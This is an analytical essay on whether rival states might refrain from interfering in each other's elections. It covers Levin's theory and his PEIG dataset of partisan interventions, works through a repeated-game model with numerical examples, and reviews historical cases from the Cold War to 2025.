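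An authoritarian ruler may therefore have a great deal to lose even when the official result is not in doubt. But evidence of fraud, and the protests it set off, frightened Putin in 2011. The American response he would fear most might be accurate reporting about his own elections or finances. Washington insists that such reporting is not interference, so offering to stop it would be awkward. Putin's complaints alone are not enough evidence to establish how exposed each side is or whether it would retaliate.

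### Levin's theory of why powers intervene

Levin first argues that a great power normally stays out of another country's election because it can often bargain with an unfriendly winner. The United States might, for example, offer more aid in return for keeping a military base. Interfering is also risky, because an unfriendly candidate who discovers it may become an enemy.

The calculation changes when two conditions hold at once:

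1. **The power fears a candidate or party.** The candidate's aims are very different from its own and also inflexible, either because the candidate is ideologically committed or because voters would punish any concession. Bargaining would then fail or cost too much, and helping an opponent to win may be cheaper.
2. **A significant local politician or party wants its help.** Foreign governments rarely know enough about another country's voters to campaign well there. The local side knows which groups matter, what they care about and which messages work.

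Levin calls these interventions "inside jobs" because of the second condition, a local partner's cooperation. The partner may ask for help or accept an offer, and the candidate usually knows. In E-International Relations' *Interview* (2022), Levin called this condition the more important of the two and said that great powers will not try to intervene in this way without a local partner.

An episode from 1968 illustrates both conditions: fear of a candidate and a willing partner. Soviet leaders feared Richard Nixon, whom they saw as fiercely anti-Soviet, and secretly offered money and other help to the campaign of his opponent, Hubert Humphrey. Humphrey was badly short of funds but refused, and without a partner the Soviet Union dropped its attempts to intervene in that election.

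In *`George Washington Must Go'*, Levin tested this account of causes mainly through four detailed case studies based on archival documents. The later book has six such studies, according to Lemke (2023), in *Review*. They include West Germany in 1953, where the United States intervened for the Christian Democrats, and Greece in 1967, where it did not intervene. Including a case without an intervention helps test whether the conditions are just as common when powers stay out. But six cases cannot show how often the theory holds, and Levin's large statistical tests concern the effects of interventions rather than their causes.

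Reciprocity plays little part in this theory, because neither condition depends on whether the target has interfered in the intervener's elections or might do so later. The risk of retaliation can discourage a power from interfering, since the candidate it tried to defeat may win and be angry. But the power expects trouble from that candidate anyway, so this risk discourages it least when it is most tempted to interfere. Levin told the Ralph Bunche Institute that the frequency of meddling depends on geopolitics and that a decade or two of very high tension would bring much more of it. He pointed to the 1950s as one of the most interventionist periods for the United States. If he is right, a pledge of restraint between rivals might last only until one of them saw a dangerous candidate and a willing partner in the same election.

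The best reply is that the theory is built largely on countries poorly placed to retaliate, so it could miss the effect of retaliation between equals. West Germany in 1953 and Greece in 1967 could hardly have interfered in an American election in return, so American officials probably did not worry about it. The National Intelligence Council attributed China's restraint in the 2020 US election partly to fear of being caught, which suggests that fear of retaliation might also restrain a state.

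### Why Levin doubts that AI will make meddling more common

In an interview with the Ralph Bunche Institute in December 2025, Levin said that most new technology would not change how often states meddle. AI may make false stories easier to produce, but "the bottleneck is knowing which fake news changes votes". This follows from the second condition of his theory. A foreign power goes to a local partner for knowledge about voters, and a program that produces convincing videos does not supply that knowledge.

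One of the fake videos of James Talarico spread widely within a day, but nobody can tell from its view count whether any viewers lived in Texas, were undecided or changed their minds.

Lemke, who otherwise found Levin's book persuasive, thought it paid too little attention to digital technology. Social media let a foreign state reach large audiences anonymously, and those audiences are now more divided and get their news from more scattered sources. Lemke suggested that a state might no longer need a willing partner, since it could put out huge quantities of material and see what happened.

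How much this weakens Levin's theory depends on what the state wants. A state that wants to help one party win still needs to know which voters to influence and how, but it needs much less knowledge to make people angry or distrustful. Levin's definition of a partisan electoral intervention excludes operations that favour no side, so he could be right about partisan interventions even if AI makes election interference as a whole more common. AI could also provide some of the knowledge that partisan interventions require, by helping a foreign state work out which messages persuade which voters. Experiments on AI persuasion can test whether it does.

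### The exception: voting machines and online voting

Levin does expect one technology, electronic voting, to matter. When a few dozen cardinals elected a pope, a foreign power could bribe the voters or the people who counted the votes. Mass elections ended this, because no outsider could bribe enough of the thousands of people counting ballots at thousands of polling stations. Electronic voting could make such interference possible again.

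Levin described to E-International Relations how a foreign state could tamper with voting machines. The machines are supposed to stay off the internet, but technicians have to update them, often with files downloaded onto a memory stick. The state could infect those files with malware that moved some votes from one candidate to another. Since polls are often wrong, a surprising result might not arouse suspicion, and Levin thought such tampering could go unnoticed for years. Online voting would be even easier to attack. His remedy is to ban electronic voting and counting and have people count paper ballots by hand.

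Many democracies are already returning to paper ballots or adding paper records, which limits the danger. Foreign powers have also helped to rig modern elections without such technology. In Guyana in 1968, the CIA secretly helped the incumbent, Forbes Burnham, to register tens of thousands of fake overseas voters. But the CIA had Burnham's help, whereas a state that could change vote totals remotely would need neither a local partner nor any knowledge of what persuades voters, so Levin's second condition would no longer restrain it.

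Advocates of reciprocity can answer that tampering, the danger Levin expects technology to increase, is also the one rivals could most easily agree to limit. But a government that already falsifies its own results has little reason to fear foreign tampering, and tampering that nobody notices cannot provoke retaliation.

### Where the views part

The case for restraint and the two sceptical views differ on several points that evidence could help to settle:

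- Whether a state interferes less after its rival has held back, and more after its rival has interfered. Reciprocity implies that it should. Levin's theory implies that feared candidates and willing partners explain the pattern better.
- Whether rivals that have exchanged pledges of non-interference then changed their behaviour, or simply accused each other of breaking them.
- Whether authoritarian leaders fear foreign interference enough to give up something valuable for relief from it, and whether democratic governments are willing to retaliate inside their countries.
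- Whether foreign states can now affect elections without a local partner.
- Whether AI helps them to find the messages that change votes, or mainly to produce more messages.
- Whether victims can identify the state responsible soon enough, and with enough confidence, to answer it.

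## When restraint without a treaty can last: a worked model

Two rivals might stay out of each other's elections without a treaty if each expects to lose more from a lasting feud than it would gain by interfering now. Economists study such arrangements with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice again and again and can react to what happened before. Wolitzky's MIT lecture notes, *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (2024), give three requirements for such cooperation. The players must care enough about the future, learn enough about each other's actions, and be willing to carry out their threats.

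### Building the model

Suppose that two states each hold an election every cycle, and that each decides every cycle whether to interfere in the other's. Five quantities matter:

- **g** is what a state gains by interfering in its rival's election.
- **c** is what the interference costs it in money, staff and effort.
- **h** is the harm a state suffers when its rival interferes.
- **δ** (delta) is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a government gives to the next cycle compared with the present one. A leader who expects to leave office soon has a low δ.
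- **p** is the probability, in each cycle, that the victim catches the interference and knows who did it.

Assume that g is greater than c, so a state gains in the short run by interfering. Assume also that h is greater than g − c, so both states are worse off when both interfere than when neither does.

Each state follows a grim trigger strategy. Each holds back until one catches the other interfering, and from then on both interfere in every cycle. The threat is credible because a state does better by interfering if its rival is going to interfere anyway.

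While both hold back, each state gets zero. In a feud, each gains g − c from its own interference and loses h from its rival's, so its net loss per cycle is h − (g − c).

Now suppose one state cheats for a single cycle. It gains g − c immediately. With probability p its rival catches it, and the feud starts in the next cycle. The weights on all the later cycles are δ, δ², δ³ and so on, which add up to δ/(1 − δ). The cheat's expected loss is therefore p × δ/(1 − δ) × [h − (g − c)]. Cheating does not pay if this loss is at least as large as the gain:

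g − c ≤ p × δ/(1 − δ) × [h − (g − c)]

Dividing by g − c and rearranging gives the condition for restraint:

**h/(g − c) ≥ 1 + (1 − δ)/(δp)**

The left side is the ratio of the harm a state suffers from its rival's interference to the net gain from its own. The right side is the smallest ratio at which the state will refrain from interfering, and it rises as governments become less patient or worse at catching each other. The same condition applies to a state that plans to keep cheating until its rival catches it.

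Meeting the condition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Permanent interference is also stable in this model, for all parameter values, because neither state gains by stopping alone. Two states already interfering with each other could easily meet the condition and still continue. Even an unenforceable pledge might help them by giving each a reason to expect the other to stop.

### A worked example

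The table uses g = 5, h = 6 and δ = 0.8. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The table shows the results when interference is expensive or cheap, and when the victim detects it every time or 30% of the time.

| Cost (c) | Chance of catching it (p) | h/(g − c) | 1 + (1 − δ)/(δp) | Can restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 1.83 | Yes |
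| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.25 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.33 | 1.83 | No |

Restraint can survive either cheaper interference or poorer detection, but not both. Lowering the cost of interference from c = 2 to c = 0.5 raises the gain from cheating from 3 to 4.5. It also cuts the loss from a feud from 3 to 1.5 per cycle, because a state in a feud can also interfere cheaply. Restraint can then last only if victims catch at least three quarters of the cheating, up from a quarter at c = 2. Evidence that AI has made interference cheap is therefore not enough to show whether restraint will last without evidence on detection.

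More patience could rescue the failed case, but δ would have to rise from 0.8 to about 0.91.

The condition has to hold for each state separately, using its own numbers. Suppose one state suffers little from interference, with h = 2. Its ratio is 0.67 at the higher cost and 0.44 at the lower one, while the right side of the condition is never below 1. That state never restrains itself, however patient it is and however good its rival's detection, because it comes out ahead even in a permanent feud. Even a rival with a great deal to lose has nothing to offer that would change that. This is the sceptics' argument about authoritarian leaders in numerical form. Whether h is that low for Moscow or Beijing is an empirical question.

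AI could also make interference more powerful, which would raise both g and h. If both double while the cost c stays at 0.5, the ratio falls from 1.33 to 1.26 and no result in the table changes. At c = 2, the same doubling lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.5, which is enough to end restraint when p = 0.3 but not when p = 1. If c doubles as well, the ratio doesn't change. Extra power for both sides therefore makes the cost less of a deterrent when c is high, but has little effect once c is low.

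### Must both sides lose?

The assumption that mutual interference hurts both states could fail, as a model in *Foreign Influence and Welfare* (Antràs and Padró i Miquel, 2008) shows. In the model, two governments can each spend resources to change the odds in the other country's election. Parties that expect this adopt policies friendlier to the foreign country, such as lower tariffs. Each country loses by being influenced and gains by influencing the other. If their power to influence is roughly equal, both can end up better off, because each government takes some account of the damage its policies do abroad, but if the imbalance is large, the weaker country loses.

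In the terms used here, h would be smaller than g − c for both countries, so neither would want restraint. This result depends on interference pulling policy towards the other country's interests. An operation that persuades voters the count was rigged brings no such benefit. The model also assumes that both countries have competitive elections, so it fits the United States and China badly.

### False accusations

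In August 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that someone, apparently Russian hackers, had tried to get into its voter database. They were actually testers whom the Michigan Democratic Party had hired to imitate a Russian attack. Under a grim trigger, a mistake like this could set off permanent retaliation.

Let f be the probability, in each cycle, that a false accusation starts a feud while both sides are holding back. The right side of the condition becomes 1 + (1 − δ + δf)/(δ(p − f)). False accusations raise it because a state that holds back may be punished anyway, and because the peace it preserves is likely to end sooner. With f = 0.05 and p = 0.3, the right side rises from 1.83 to 2.2, so the arrangement that survived poor detection at c = 2 now fails. Even where the condition still holds, a 5 per cent risk in each cycle leaves only about a 60 per cent chance that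 the peace lasts ten cycles.

A more forgiving rule limits the damage. Wolitzky describes a "tolerant" grim trigger, under which players sometimes overlook a bad signal, and notes that limiting the length of punishment can have the same effect. But a shorter punishment deters less. In the example with no false accusations and c = 2, two cycles of retaliation are enough to deter a state that is certain to be caught. If its rival catches only three cheats in ten, retaliation must last nine cycles, which is 36 years for American presidential elections.

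When the evidence shows which side cheated, a less wasteful remedy is for the offender to compensate the victim, for example by tolerating one round of interference without retaliating. Cooperation then resumes. In Wolitzky's version, if the offender refuses, cooperation ends for good. A state that denies the original offence would find such a penalty hard to accept.

The model also assumes that both sides know when one has caught the other, but intelligence agencies often keep their evidence secret. Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, shows why this secrecy can matter even when the evidence is very good. If each player has a private signal, unrelated to what the other sees, and fully expects the other to cooperate, it will dismiss a bad signal as an error. The other player can then cheat safely. Cooperation can survive under more complicated strategies, or if the players announce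 what they have seen. Rivals relying on a simple threat therefore have a reason to tell each other promptly about suspected interference.

### More than two interveners

Russia and Iran both targeted the 2020 US election, so if only one had held back, the United States would still have faced interference from the other. When several states interfere, h must count only the harm that one rival adds, because that is all its restraint can remove. That harm could be small if several states are spreading the same false claims, and a smaller h lowers the left side of the condition. More suspects also make it harder to identify the culprit, which lowers p and raises the right side.

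### A winner who does not punish

In the model so far, every victim that catches its rival retaliates, but a winner whom the foreign state helped may choose not to. Voters may not object much. *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* reports experiments in which Americans were less likely to want retaliation when the foreign power had aided their own party.

To account for this, we multiply p by the chance that a government punishes the interference it detects. If that chance is one half, even perfect detection is equivalent to p = 0.5, and the right side rises to 1.5. Restraint then fails at c = 0.5 but holds at c = 2. If p is 0.3 before this adjustment, the right side is 2.67 and restraint fails at both costs.

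More effective interference is also less likely to bring retaliation, because it is more likely to put its beneficiary in office. More powerful AI could therefore undermine restraint even if it raised g and h equally.

### An arms race within one election

The repeated game reduces an election to a single choice on each side. Dewhurst, Danforth and Dodds (2019), in *Noncooperative dynamics in election interference*, model what happens during the campaign. One player, Red, is the interfering country's intelligence service and wants candidate A to win. The other, Blue, is the domestic intelligence service of the country holding the election and wants to keep Red's effect small.

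Support for the two candidates changes at random, and each player can push it in one direction by spending on operations. Doubling the effort quadruples its cost. A player may also benefit from making the other side spend. At every moment, each player chooses its best level of effort given the state of the race, the time left and the other player's strategy.

The main result is that spending depends on how the players value the outcome. It stays fairly moderate if a slightly better result is worth slightly more to each of them. But in simulations where each player benefits strongly from the other's spending, an arms race starts if even one player sees the outcome as all or nothing. Red might care only whether candidate A wins, for example, or Blue might regard any shift beyond a fixed margin as complete failure. In the arms race, both sides' efforts grow faster than exponentially as election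 day approaches.

Dewhurst and colleagues compared the model with the 2016 US presidential election. They used opinion polls, and they took 363,131 tweets that Russian troll accounts sent in the 102 days before the election as a proxy for Red's effort. They had no direct data on Blue's effort, so they inferred it with a statistical model and then adjusted the game's 23 parameters to match. The game fit the inferred efforts poorly for the first two weeks after the Democratic convention, but well from then until the election.

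This is weak support, because a model with so many adjustable parameters can match the data from a single campaign fairly easily, and the paper reports two different sets of best-fitting values for the same settings. The fit also does not show that the tweets changed anyone's vote.

In the repeated game, the arms-race result affects both the temptation to cheat and how much a feud costs. If a feud means escalating spending in every campaign, it costs both sides more than a fixed c implies, and fear of it should restrain them more. But an all-or-nothing attitude also raises the stakes of the election at hand. In the example with c = 2 and p = 0.3, the expected loss from cheating is 3.6. One election in which interference was worth 5.7 instead of the usual 5 would make cheating the better choice. Levin's theory predicts interference in such elections, when a power especially fears one of the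 candidates.

### Uncertainty about who attacked

In the repeated game, p covers both noticing the interference and identifying the culprit. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) separates the two in a model with several possible attackers and one defender. At most one attacker has an opportunity at a time, and it attacks if the benefit outweighs the extra risk of retaliation. The defender then receives an imperfect signal and decides whom, if anyone, to punish. It gains from punishing the guilty party but loses from punishing an innocent one.

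The defender can make three kinds of mistake:

- **False alarm:** it sees an attack when there was none.
- **Detection failure:** it misses a real attack.
- **Misidentification:** it blames the wrong attacker.

If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender has more reason to blame it for any suspicious event and less reason to blame anyone else. The other attackers then face less retaliation, so they attack more as well. In 2018, according to American officials, Russian military intelligence routed its attack on the Winter Olympics in South Korea through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was a plausible suspect because it already had a reputation for hacking.

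"Imperfect attribution makes deterrence multilateral," Wolitzky told MIT News. A defender that automatically blames Russia and China gives Iran and North Korea room to attack. A third state can therefore disrupt a tacit agreement between two rivals just by becoming more active, even if it never tries to frame either of them.

Better attribution often strengthens deterrence. In this model, reducing false alarms always does, and so does detecting more attacks if the defender can correctly identify the newly detected attackers. But Baliga and colleagues found that some improvements weaken deterrence. In one of their examples, the United States retaliates with some probability after an attack that seems to come from North Korean servers, and North Korea attacks a quarter of the time. American analysts then discover a piece of code that proves North Korea was responsible, but they can find it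 in only a quarter of North Korean attacks. When they don't find it, the United States has more reason to suspect a false alarm, so it retaliates less often. North Korea responds by raising its attack rate from a quarter to a third.

In another example, Iran faces Israel and Saudi Arabia. Iran learns to detect every Israeli attack, but many of them now look like Saudi attacks. It can no longer be confident enough about who attacked to punish either country, so both attack at every opportunity. An AI detector that flagged more fake videos without showing who made them could have a similar effect.

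A defender does better if it can commit in advance to a rule for retaliating, because all the attackers then attack less. The best rule puts more weight on clear evidence and may call for less retaliation than before when the evidence is ambiguous. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) found in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* that a defender with imperfect attribution can sometimes deter an attacker by signalling its ability to retaliate, even if the attacker cannot verify the signal.

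Neither the Red and Blue model nor the imperfect-attribution model includes reciprocal restraint. In the first, Blue never interferes in Red's elections, and the game ends on election day. In the second, the defender can retaliate but never chooses whether to attack first, so it cannot offer restraint in return for the attacker's. Baliga and colleagues acknowledge that real states play both roles, and suggest that this could either spread retaliation from country to country or stop it where a victim cannot tell whom to blame. Both models also leave out the possibility that an attack changes who governs the victim, and therefore who decides how to respond.

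### What the evidence has to supply

Nobody can put exact values on these quantities, but rough comparisons would be enough to rule some outcomes in or out. The most useful comparison is between h and g − c for each rival. If either side gains more from interfering than it loses from the other's interference, reciprocity cannot restrain that side, whatever the values of the remaining quantities.

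If both sides pass that test, p and δ matter too. An estimate of p has to account for how often victims retaliate after identifying a culprit, and it has to be weighed against f, the rate of false accusations. Estimating δ would require evidence of how much weight leaders give to later elections, and how often a rival cares enough about a single election to accept a feud in order to influence it.

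## What the counts of past interventions show

If fear of retaliation restrains rival powers, the historical record should show some sign of it. Levin's PEIG dataset is the best place to start, because it compares the elections in which Washington or Moscow took sides with all the competitive elections held in the same years.

### How Levin built PEIG

Most of the interventions were secret, so Levin could not rely on newspapers. For the American cases, Levin started with a list by William Blum, a critic of US foreign policy, and a database of alleged CIA activities by Ralph McGehee, a former CIA agent. Both compilers had strong political views and sometimes used doubtful sources, so Levin checked each case against better evidence, including declassified CIA histories, officials' memoirs, and the reports of the Church and Pike committees, which investigated the CIA for Congress in the 1970s.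 Levin also searched the State Department's published diplomatic records and made two long visits to the US National Archives to settle doubtful cases.

The main source for the Soviet cases was the Mitrokhin archive. Vasili Mitrokhin, a disgruntled KGB archivist, spent 12 years summarising secret files and smuggled the notes to the West after the Cold War. Levin also used records of Soviet payments to foreign communist parties and documents that dissidents had copied in Moscow. Overt interventions were easier to find. Levin searched for them in the archives of *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Guardian*, a British paper included to protect against American bias.

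False accusations of meddling were common, so the dataset counts a covert intervention only if there is strong evidence for it, such as an official admission, government documents, testimony from an official who took part, or reporting by journalists with excellent government sources. The first version of the dataset stops at the end of 2000 to allow time for later covert interventions to become public.

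PEIG can still miss interventions. An election has no entry if Levin found no good evidence of American or Russian intervention, even if Britain, France or China intervened. American files are also more open than Russian ones, which could exaggerate the American share. As some indirect evidence against this, Levin notes that the United States carried out 69 per cent of the recorded electoral interventions and a similar share, 64 per cent, of the two powers' major military interventions in the same years.

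Levin also found that the covert cases were not mostly bungled ones that had come to light, since only five of them, or 6.6 per cent, became public before the election was over. This supports the dataset, but it also suggests that reciprocity is a weaker restraint, because voters almost never learned of a secret intervention in time to react, though their governments may sometimes have known more.

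### How often the powers intervened, and with what effect

Levin counted 117 partisan electoral interventions between 1946 and 2000, 81 by the United States and 36 by the Soviet Union or Russia. One or both powers intervened in about one in nine of the 937 competitive elections for a national executive held worldwide in that period. They kept 64.1 per cent of the interventions covert.

The second version runs to 2014. According to Levin, it covers 25.5 per cent more time and contains 37.4 per cent more cases, which implies a total of about 161. The rate rises to about one election in eight. But Levin rechecked the earlier years for cases that the first version had missed or could not confirm, so the larger total does not show that the powers began to meddle more often. Levin said in HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections* (2024) that the problem had become somewhat more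 common because more countries now hold competitive elections. By then Levin's tally had passed 180.

Interventions seem to work often enough to be tempting. In a statistical comparison of 698 elections in 121 countries, Levin found that an intervention added about 3 percentage points to the vote share of the side it helped. A swing of that size from winner to loser, in the decisive states, would have reversed seven of the 14 US presidential elections from 1960 to 2012. An update to this study repeated a key test and detected no change in the effect after the Cold War.

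Yugoslavia's 2000 presidential election shows that a shift of a few percentage points can affect who takes power. The United States publicly promised to lift sanctions if Slobodan Milosevic lost power. Opposition candidate Vojislav Kostunica won outright in the first round with 51.7 per cent of the vote. Levin, in *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?*, estimates that without American help the two would have been nearly tied, which would have given Milosevic a chance to steal the election.

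A statistical average cannot completely separate the effect of an intervention from the reasons for choosing that election. If the powers simply backed likely winners, their help would look more effective than it was. In the dissertation behind the dataset, Levin acknowledges that a direct statistical test would have been better, but the data for one did not exist. But at least 76 per cent of the parties and candidates that received help were shut out of power, in decline or struggling to keep office, which makes it less likely that the powers were just backing likely winners.

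In 44.4 per cent of the cases, the same power had intervened in the same country before, usually in the previous election. The United States, for example, worked against Salvador Allende in Chile in both 1964 and 1970. According to Levin, powers intervened again because the original threat remained, though bureaucratic habit may have played a part.

The targets' reactions did not deter the powers from intervening. Most targets reacted mildly even when they had cause for anger. Levin told HKU Bulletin that when an intervention fails, the new government usually rebuilds relations with the power that opposed it. In Chile, the intervening power punished the target instead. After Allende won in 1970, Richard Nixon told the head of the CIA to remove him by any means necessary and to "make the Chilean economy scream", according to Levin's interview with the Ralph Bunche Institute.

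This fits the model of repeated dealings, in which a threat restrains nobody if the victim is unlikely to carry it out. But the evidence is mostly about how superpowers treated weaker countries, and a weak country's forgiveness is a poor guide to how a rival would behave.

### Why the rarity of double interventions matters

American officials and agents who later defended these operations often said that the other side was doing the same. Levin cites the memoir of former CIA director William Colby as an example. If they were right, the two powers should often have backed opposing sides in the same election. They did so in only seven elections, or 6.3 per cent of those in which either intervened. Levin is unlikely to have missed many others, because he made a special effort to look for Soviet activity wherever there was American activity, and vice versa.

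Some sources claimed that a different hostile state was helping the other side, such as Libya in Mauritius in 1982 or Iran in Israel in 1996. There are only about half a dozen of these claims, and the evidence is often weak. A few claims of rival interference were lies. In 1953 Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, accused some Social Democrats of taking East German money. He knew the charge was false, and was receiving open American help at the time.

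Double interventions were rare, but they happened more often than chance would predict. If the two powers had chosen their targets independently and at random from the 937 elections, both would have intervened in about three. The United States intervened in 19 per cent of the elections in which Moscow did, and in about 8 per cent of the others. Some of the overlap may be retaliation, but the numbers are small, and both powers cared about some of the same countries. Italy, for example, was among the most frequent targets of each.

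Even if every double intervention were a reply to the rival, replies would account for few of the interventions. In 74 of the 81 elections where the United States intervened, there was no known Soviet or Russian intervention, so Colby's kind of justification fits the record badly. The United States also usually did not respond to Soviet or Russian interventions, staying out of 29 of the 36 elections where they occurred. Officials may sometimes have acted on a mistaken belief about their rival's plans, and Levin does not rule this out.

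A power could also retaliate in a different country, for instance by intervening in Finland because its rival had intervened in Japan. The count of double interventions would miss such replies, but they should make the two powers' activity rise and fall together. There was no obvious pattern of this kind. American interventions were frequent early in the Cold War, declined around the time of Vietnam and détente, and picked up again in the early to mid-1980s. Soviet interventions generally increased until the 1970s and then declined, so they peaked while American interventions were less frequent. Figures by decade are too coarse to rule out short exchanges of retaliation, but they show no sign that American restraint led to Soviet restraint.

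This evidence weighs against tit-for-tat in third countries. We can infer much less from it about whether two rivals would leave each other's elections alone, because neither rival's own government was at stake in those countries.

### Rivals that could be paid back in kind

The Cold War is a poor test of whether mutual vulnerability restrains election interference, because the Soviet Union held no competitive elections for the United States to influence in return.

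Soviet leaders tried to affect American elections. In January 1960 their ambassador in Washington, Mikhail Menshikov, told Adlai Stevenson that Moscow hoped he would run for president and asked how the Soviet press could help. Stevenson refused, and Hubert Humphrey also refused Soviet help in 1968. Vasili Mitrokhin's notes on KGB files describe more aggressive efforts. In 1976 the KGB forged an FBI document claiming that Senator Henry Jackson, a hawkish candidate for the Democratic nomination, was homosexual, and sent copies to newspapers. In 1983 it told its officers in the United States to start planning for Ronald Reagan's defeat in the 1984 election, in which he won 49 of the 50 states.

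Under PEIG's rules, an offer does not count as an intervention if the candidate turns it down and nothing follows. The 1976 forgery was covert disinformation about a rival candidate, a method PEIG covers, but its target was seeking a party's nomination. The plan against Reagan comes closest to what the dataset is meant to capture. In each case, Soviet leaders had little reason to fear that the United States would respond in kind. Stevenson's refusal stopped them in 1960, as Levin's theory of local partners would predict.

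Washington interfered in Soviet politics in other ways. *Covert Regime Change* (O'Rourke 2018) lists American attempts to weaken or overthrow the Soviet government between 1949 and 1959, including support for separatists in Ukraine and the Baltic republics. Each superpower could therefore try to subvert the other, but their methods were so different that neither could easily match what the other had done.

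Russia's elections in the 1990s are a better test. PEIG codes the 1996 presidential election as an American intervention. The effort included an International Monetary Fund loan, of which the United States was responsible for about $5–6 billion in today's money, and campaign experts whom the United States secretly flew in at its own expense. Twenty years later, Russia interfered in an American presidential election.

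Russia's 2016 operation does not fit well as repayment for American help in Russia's 1996 election. Boris Yeltsin, the sitting president in 1996, benefited from that help, so the Russian government had nothing to avenge, and Putin, who ordered the 2016 operation, was Yeltsin's chosen successor. A more plausible grievance is American support for election monitors and Hillary Clinton's criticism of Russia's 2011 parliamentary vote. But PEIG excludes ordinary election monitoring and criticism that comes without a concrete threat or promise. Anyone applying its rules to 2016 would record a Russian intervention with no recent American one before it, even if Putin saw the operation as retaliation. A test of reciprocity that uses PEIG can therefore miss retaliation of this kind.

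Both versions of PEIG also end before the 2016 operation. Levin examines the operation separately in his 2020 book *Meddling in the Ballot Box*, according to New Books Network's "Dov H. Levin, *Meddling in the Ballot Box*." Levin thinks the stolen emails won Trump the election. Part of the evidence is that people who had looked at the emails on WikiLeaks were more likely to vote for Trump, though people who already disliked Clinton may also have been more likely to look.

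Way and Casey are more doubtful in *Russian Foreign Election Interventions Since 1991* (2018). They point out that Clinton's support recovered quickly after the first big release of emails in July and rose after the second in October, when a damaging recording of Trump also appeared. They conclude only that nobody has shown the operation was decisive, not that it had no effect.

Way and Casey found 27 cases of Russian interference between 1991 and 2017. The 11 cases up to 2014 were all in former Soviet countries, while the 16 from 2015 onwards were mostly in Western democracies. Their definition is wider than Levin's and includes referendums and the hacking of political parties, so the two totals are not comparable.

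Way and Casey found no Russian interference in Western elections for more than two decades after the Soviet collapse. A tacit agreement based on reciprocity seems an unlikely explanation. The United States helped Yeltsin near the start of this period, and Russia did not respond by interfering in the American elections of 1996 or 2000. Both powers also intervened in Ukraine in 2004, according to HKU Bulletin. Russia may have left Western elections alone because it was weak, had other priorities or lacked the cheap access to foreign voters that social media later provided.

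In a few earlier cases, both rivals held elections. Levin describes how France tried to prevent George Washington's re-election in 1796, and how Britain secretly intervened in a French election the next year in the hope of a parliament that would end the revolution. In the 1870s and 1880s Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, intervened in several elections in France, which Germany had recently defeated in war. France could have responded in kind, since Germans also elected a parliament. But the two countries were not equally exposed to interference, because the German emperor appointed the chancellor and no election result could remove Bismarck directly.

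India and Pakistan are a closer modern match, since both hold contested national elections and they have fought several wars against each other. While campaigning in the Indian state of Gujarat in 2017, Narendra Modi accused Pakistan of interfering in the state election, which Pakistan denied. In April 2019, shortly before India's general election, Facebook removed pages and accounts that it linked to employees of the Pakistani military's public relations office. Days later Imran Khan, then Pakistan's prime minister, told foreign journalists that peace talks might have a better chance if Modi's party won.

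PEIG does not cover either country as an intervener, and its rules would exclude Khan's remark anyway because it carried no specific threat or promise. These episodes show that two electoral democracies can suspect each other of meddling without any obvious exchange of major interventions, but they do not show why. The Pakistani army's hold over politics limits what an Indian operation could achieve by changing votes. Indian politicians often gain from hostility to Pakistan, so visible Pakistani support would probably hurt a party there. Either of these conditions could keep interference low without any fear of retaliation.

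### The open American interventions of 2025

Three American interventions in 2025 show that general vulnerability to interference does little to restrain a great power dealing with weaker states. Donald Trump supported the right-wing candidate in Poland's presidential election, threatened to withhold aid from Argentina, and backed a candidate in Honduras while warning of "hell to pay" over alleged fraud.

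The Argentine intervention was unusual mainly for its cost. Levin told the Ralph Bunche Institute that explicit threats or promises appear in more than 30 per cent of cases since the end of the Cold War. But the US Treasury also promised to defend the Argentine peso with nearly $20 billion, and immediately bought about $1.5 billion worth of pesos. Levin knew of only a handful of cases since 1945 in which the United States had risked so much. The 1948 intervention in Italy, one of the largest, cost about $2.9 billion in today's money. Levin also thought it odd for the United States to help someone as ideologically extreme as Javier Milei, a self-described anarcho-capitalist, and suspected that Trump saw Milei as a kindred spirit.

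The cases in Argentina, Poland and Honduras might not all qualify for PEIG. Argentina's election was legislative and did not decide who held the presidency. In Poland, an endorsement alone would fail the cost test, but a specific promise could pass it. Honduras was choosing a president, and a public threat to its voters would be a standard overt intervention.

By 2025 the United States had experienced Russian interference in several elections and knew how exposed it was, yet it still intervened openly in three other countries. These cases undermine the idea that countries give up interference after suffering it. They do not refute the idea that equals might restrain each other, because none of the three targets was a rival with a realistic prospect of swinging an American election in return.

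The counts also suggest that a state that cuts back on one method of interference can shift to another. Knake notes that most American interference since the Cold War has been overt. A rival that counted only secret operations would see the United States interfering less, but it might see little improvement if it also counted public threats.

### Restraint that leaves nothing to count

The apparent decline in covert American election interference is the clearest candidate for restraint. David Shimer interviewed more than 130 officials, including eight former CIA directors. *A Modern-Day History of American Covert Action* recounts that they described only one confirmed CIA operation of the old kind this century, in Serbia in 2000, when the agency gave millions of dollars to Milosevic's opponents. Bill Clinton confirmed that he approved it. Shimer told CBS News that it was the last such operation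 on record.

Four years later the Bush administration considered a similar plan for Iraq's first parliamentary election after the invasion. American intelligence agencies expected Washington's preferred candidate, Ayad Allawi, to lose, and believed that Iran was helping the other side with money, activists and threats. If states normally respond to a rival's interference with their own, the United States had an obvious occasion to do so here. But CIA officials did not want the job, congressional leaders objected, and the White House dropped the plan. Allawi lost heavily in January 2005, and a coalition close to Iran took power.

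The officials who spoke to Shimer gave two main reasons. Exposure would have been disastrous for a government that claimed to have invaded Iraq to make it democratic, and some thought such methods were wrong now that the Cold War was over. Fear that Iran would retaliate in an American election was not one of them. A count of interventions would not include the covert plan or the argument that stopped it.

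David Petraeus, who led the CIA in 2011 and 2012, gave Shimer a reason much closer to mutual vulnerability: "If you're in a glass house, don't throw stones." He added that the United States was "the biggest glass house" when it came to internet connections. This is the best direct evidence that exposure at home can discourage interference abroad. But Petraeus gave these interviews after the 2016 operation, and he described a general reluctance rather than a particular plan that fear of Russia had stopped. The restraint was also unconditional, since an American government that feels exposed to everyone has a reason to support a norm against covert interference even if Moscow keeps breaking it.

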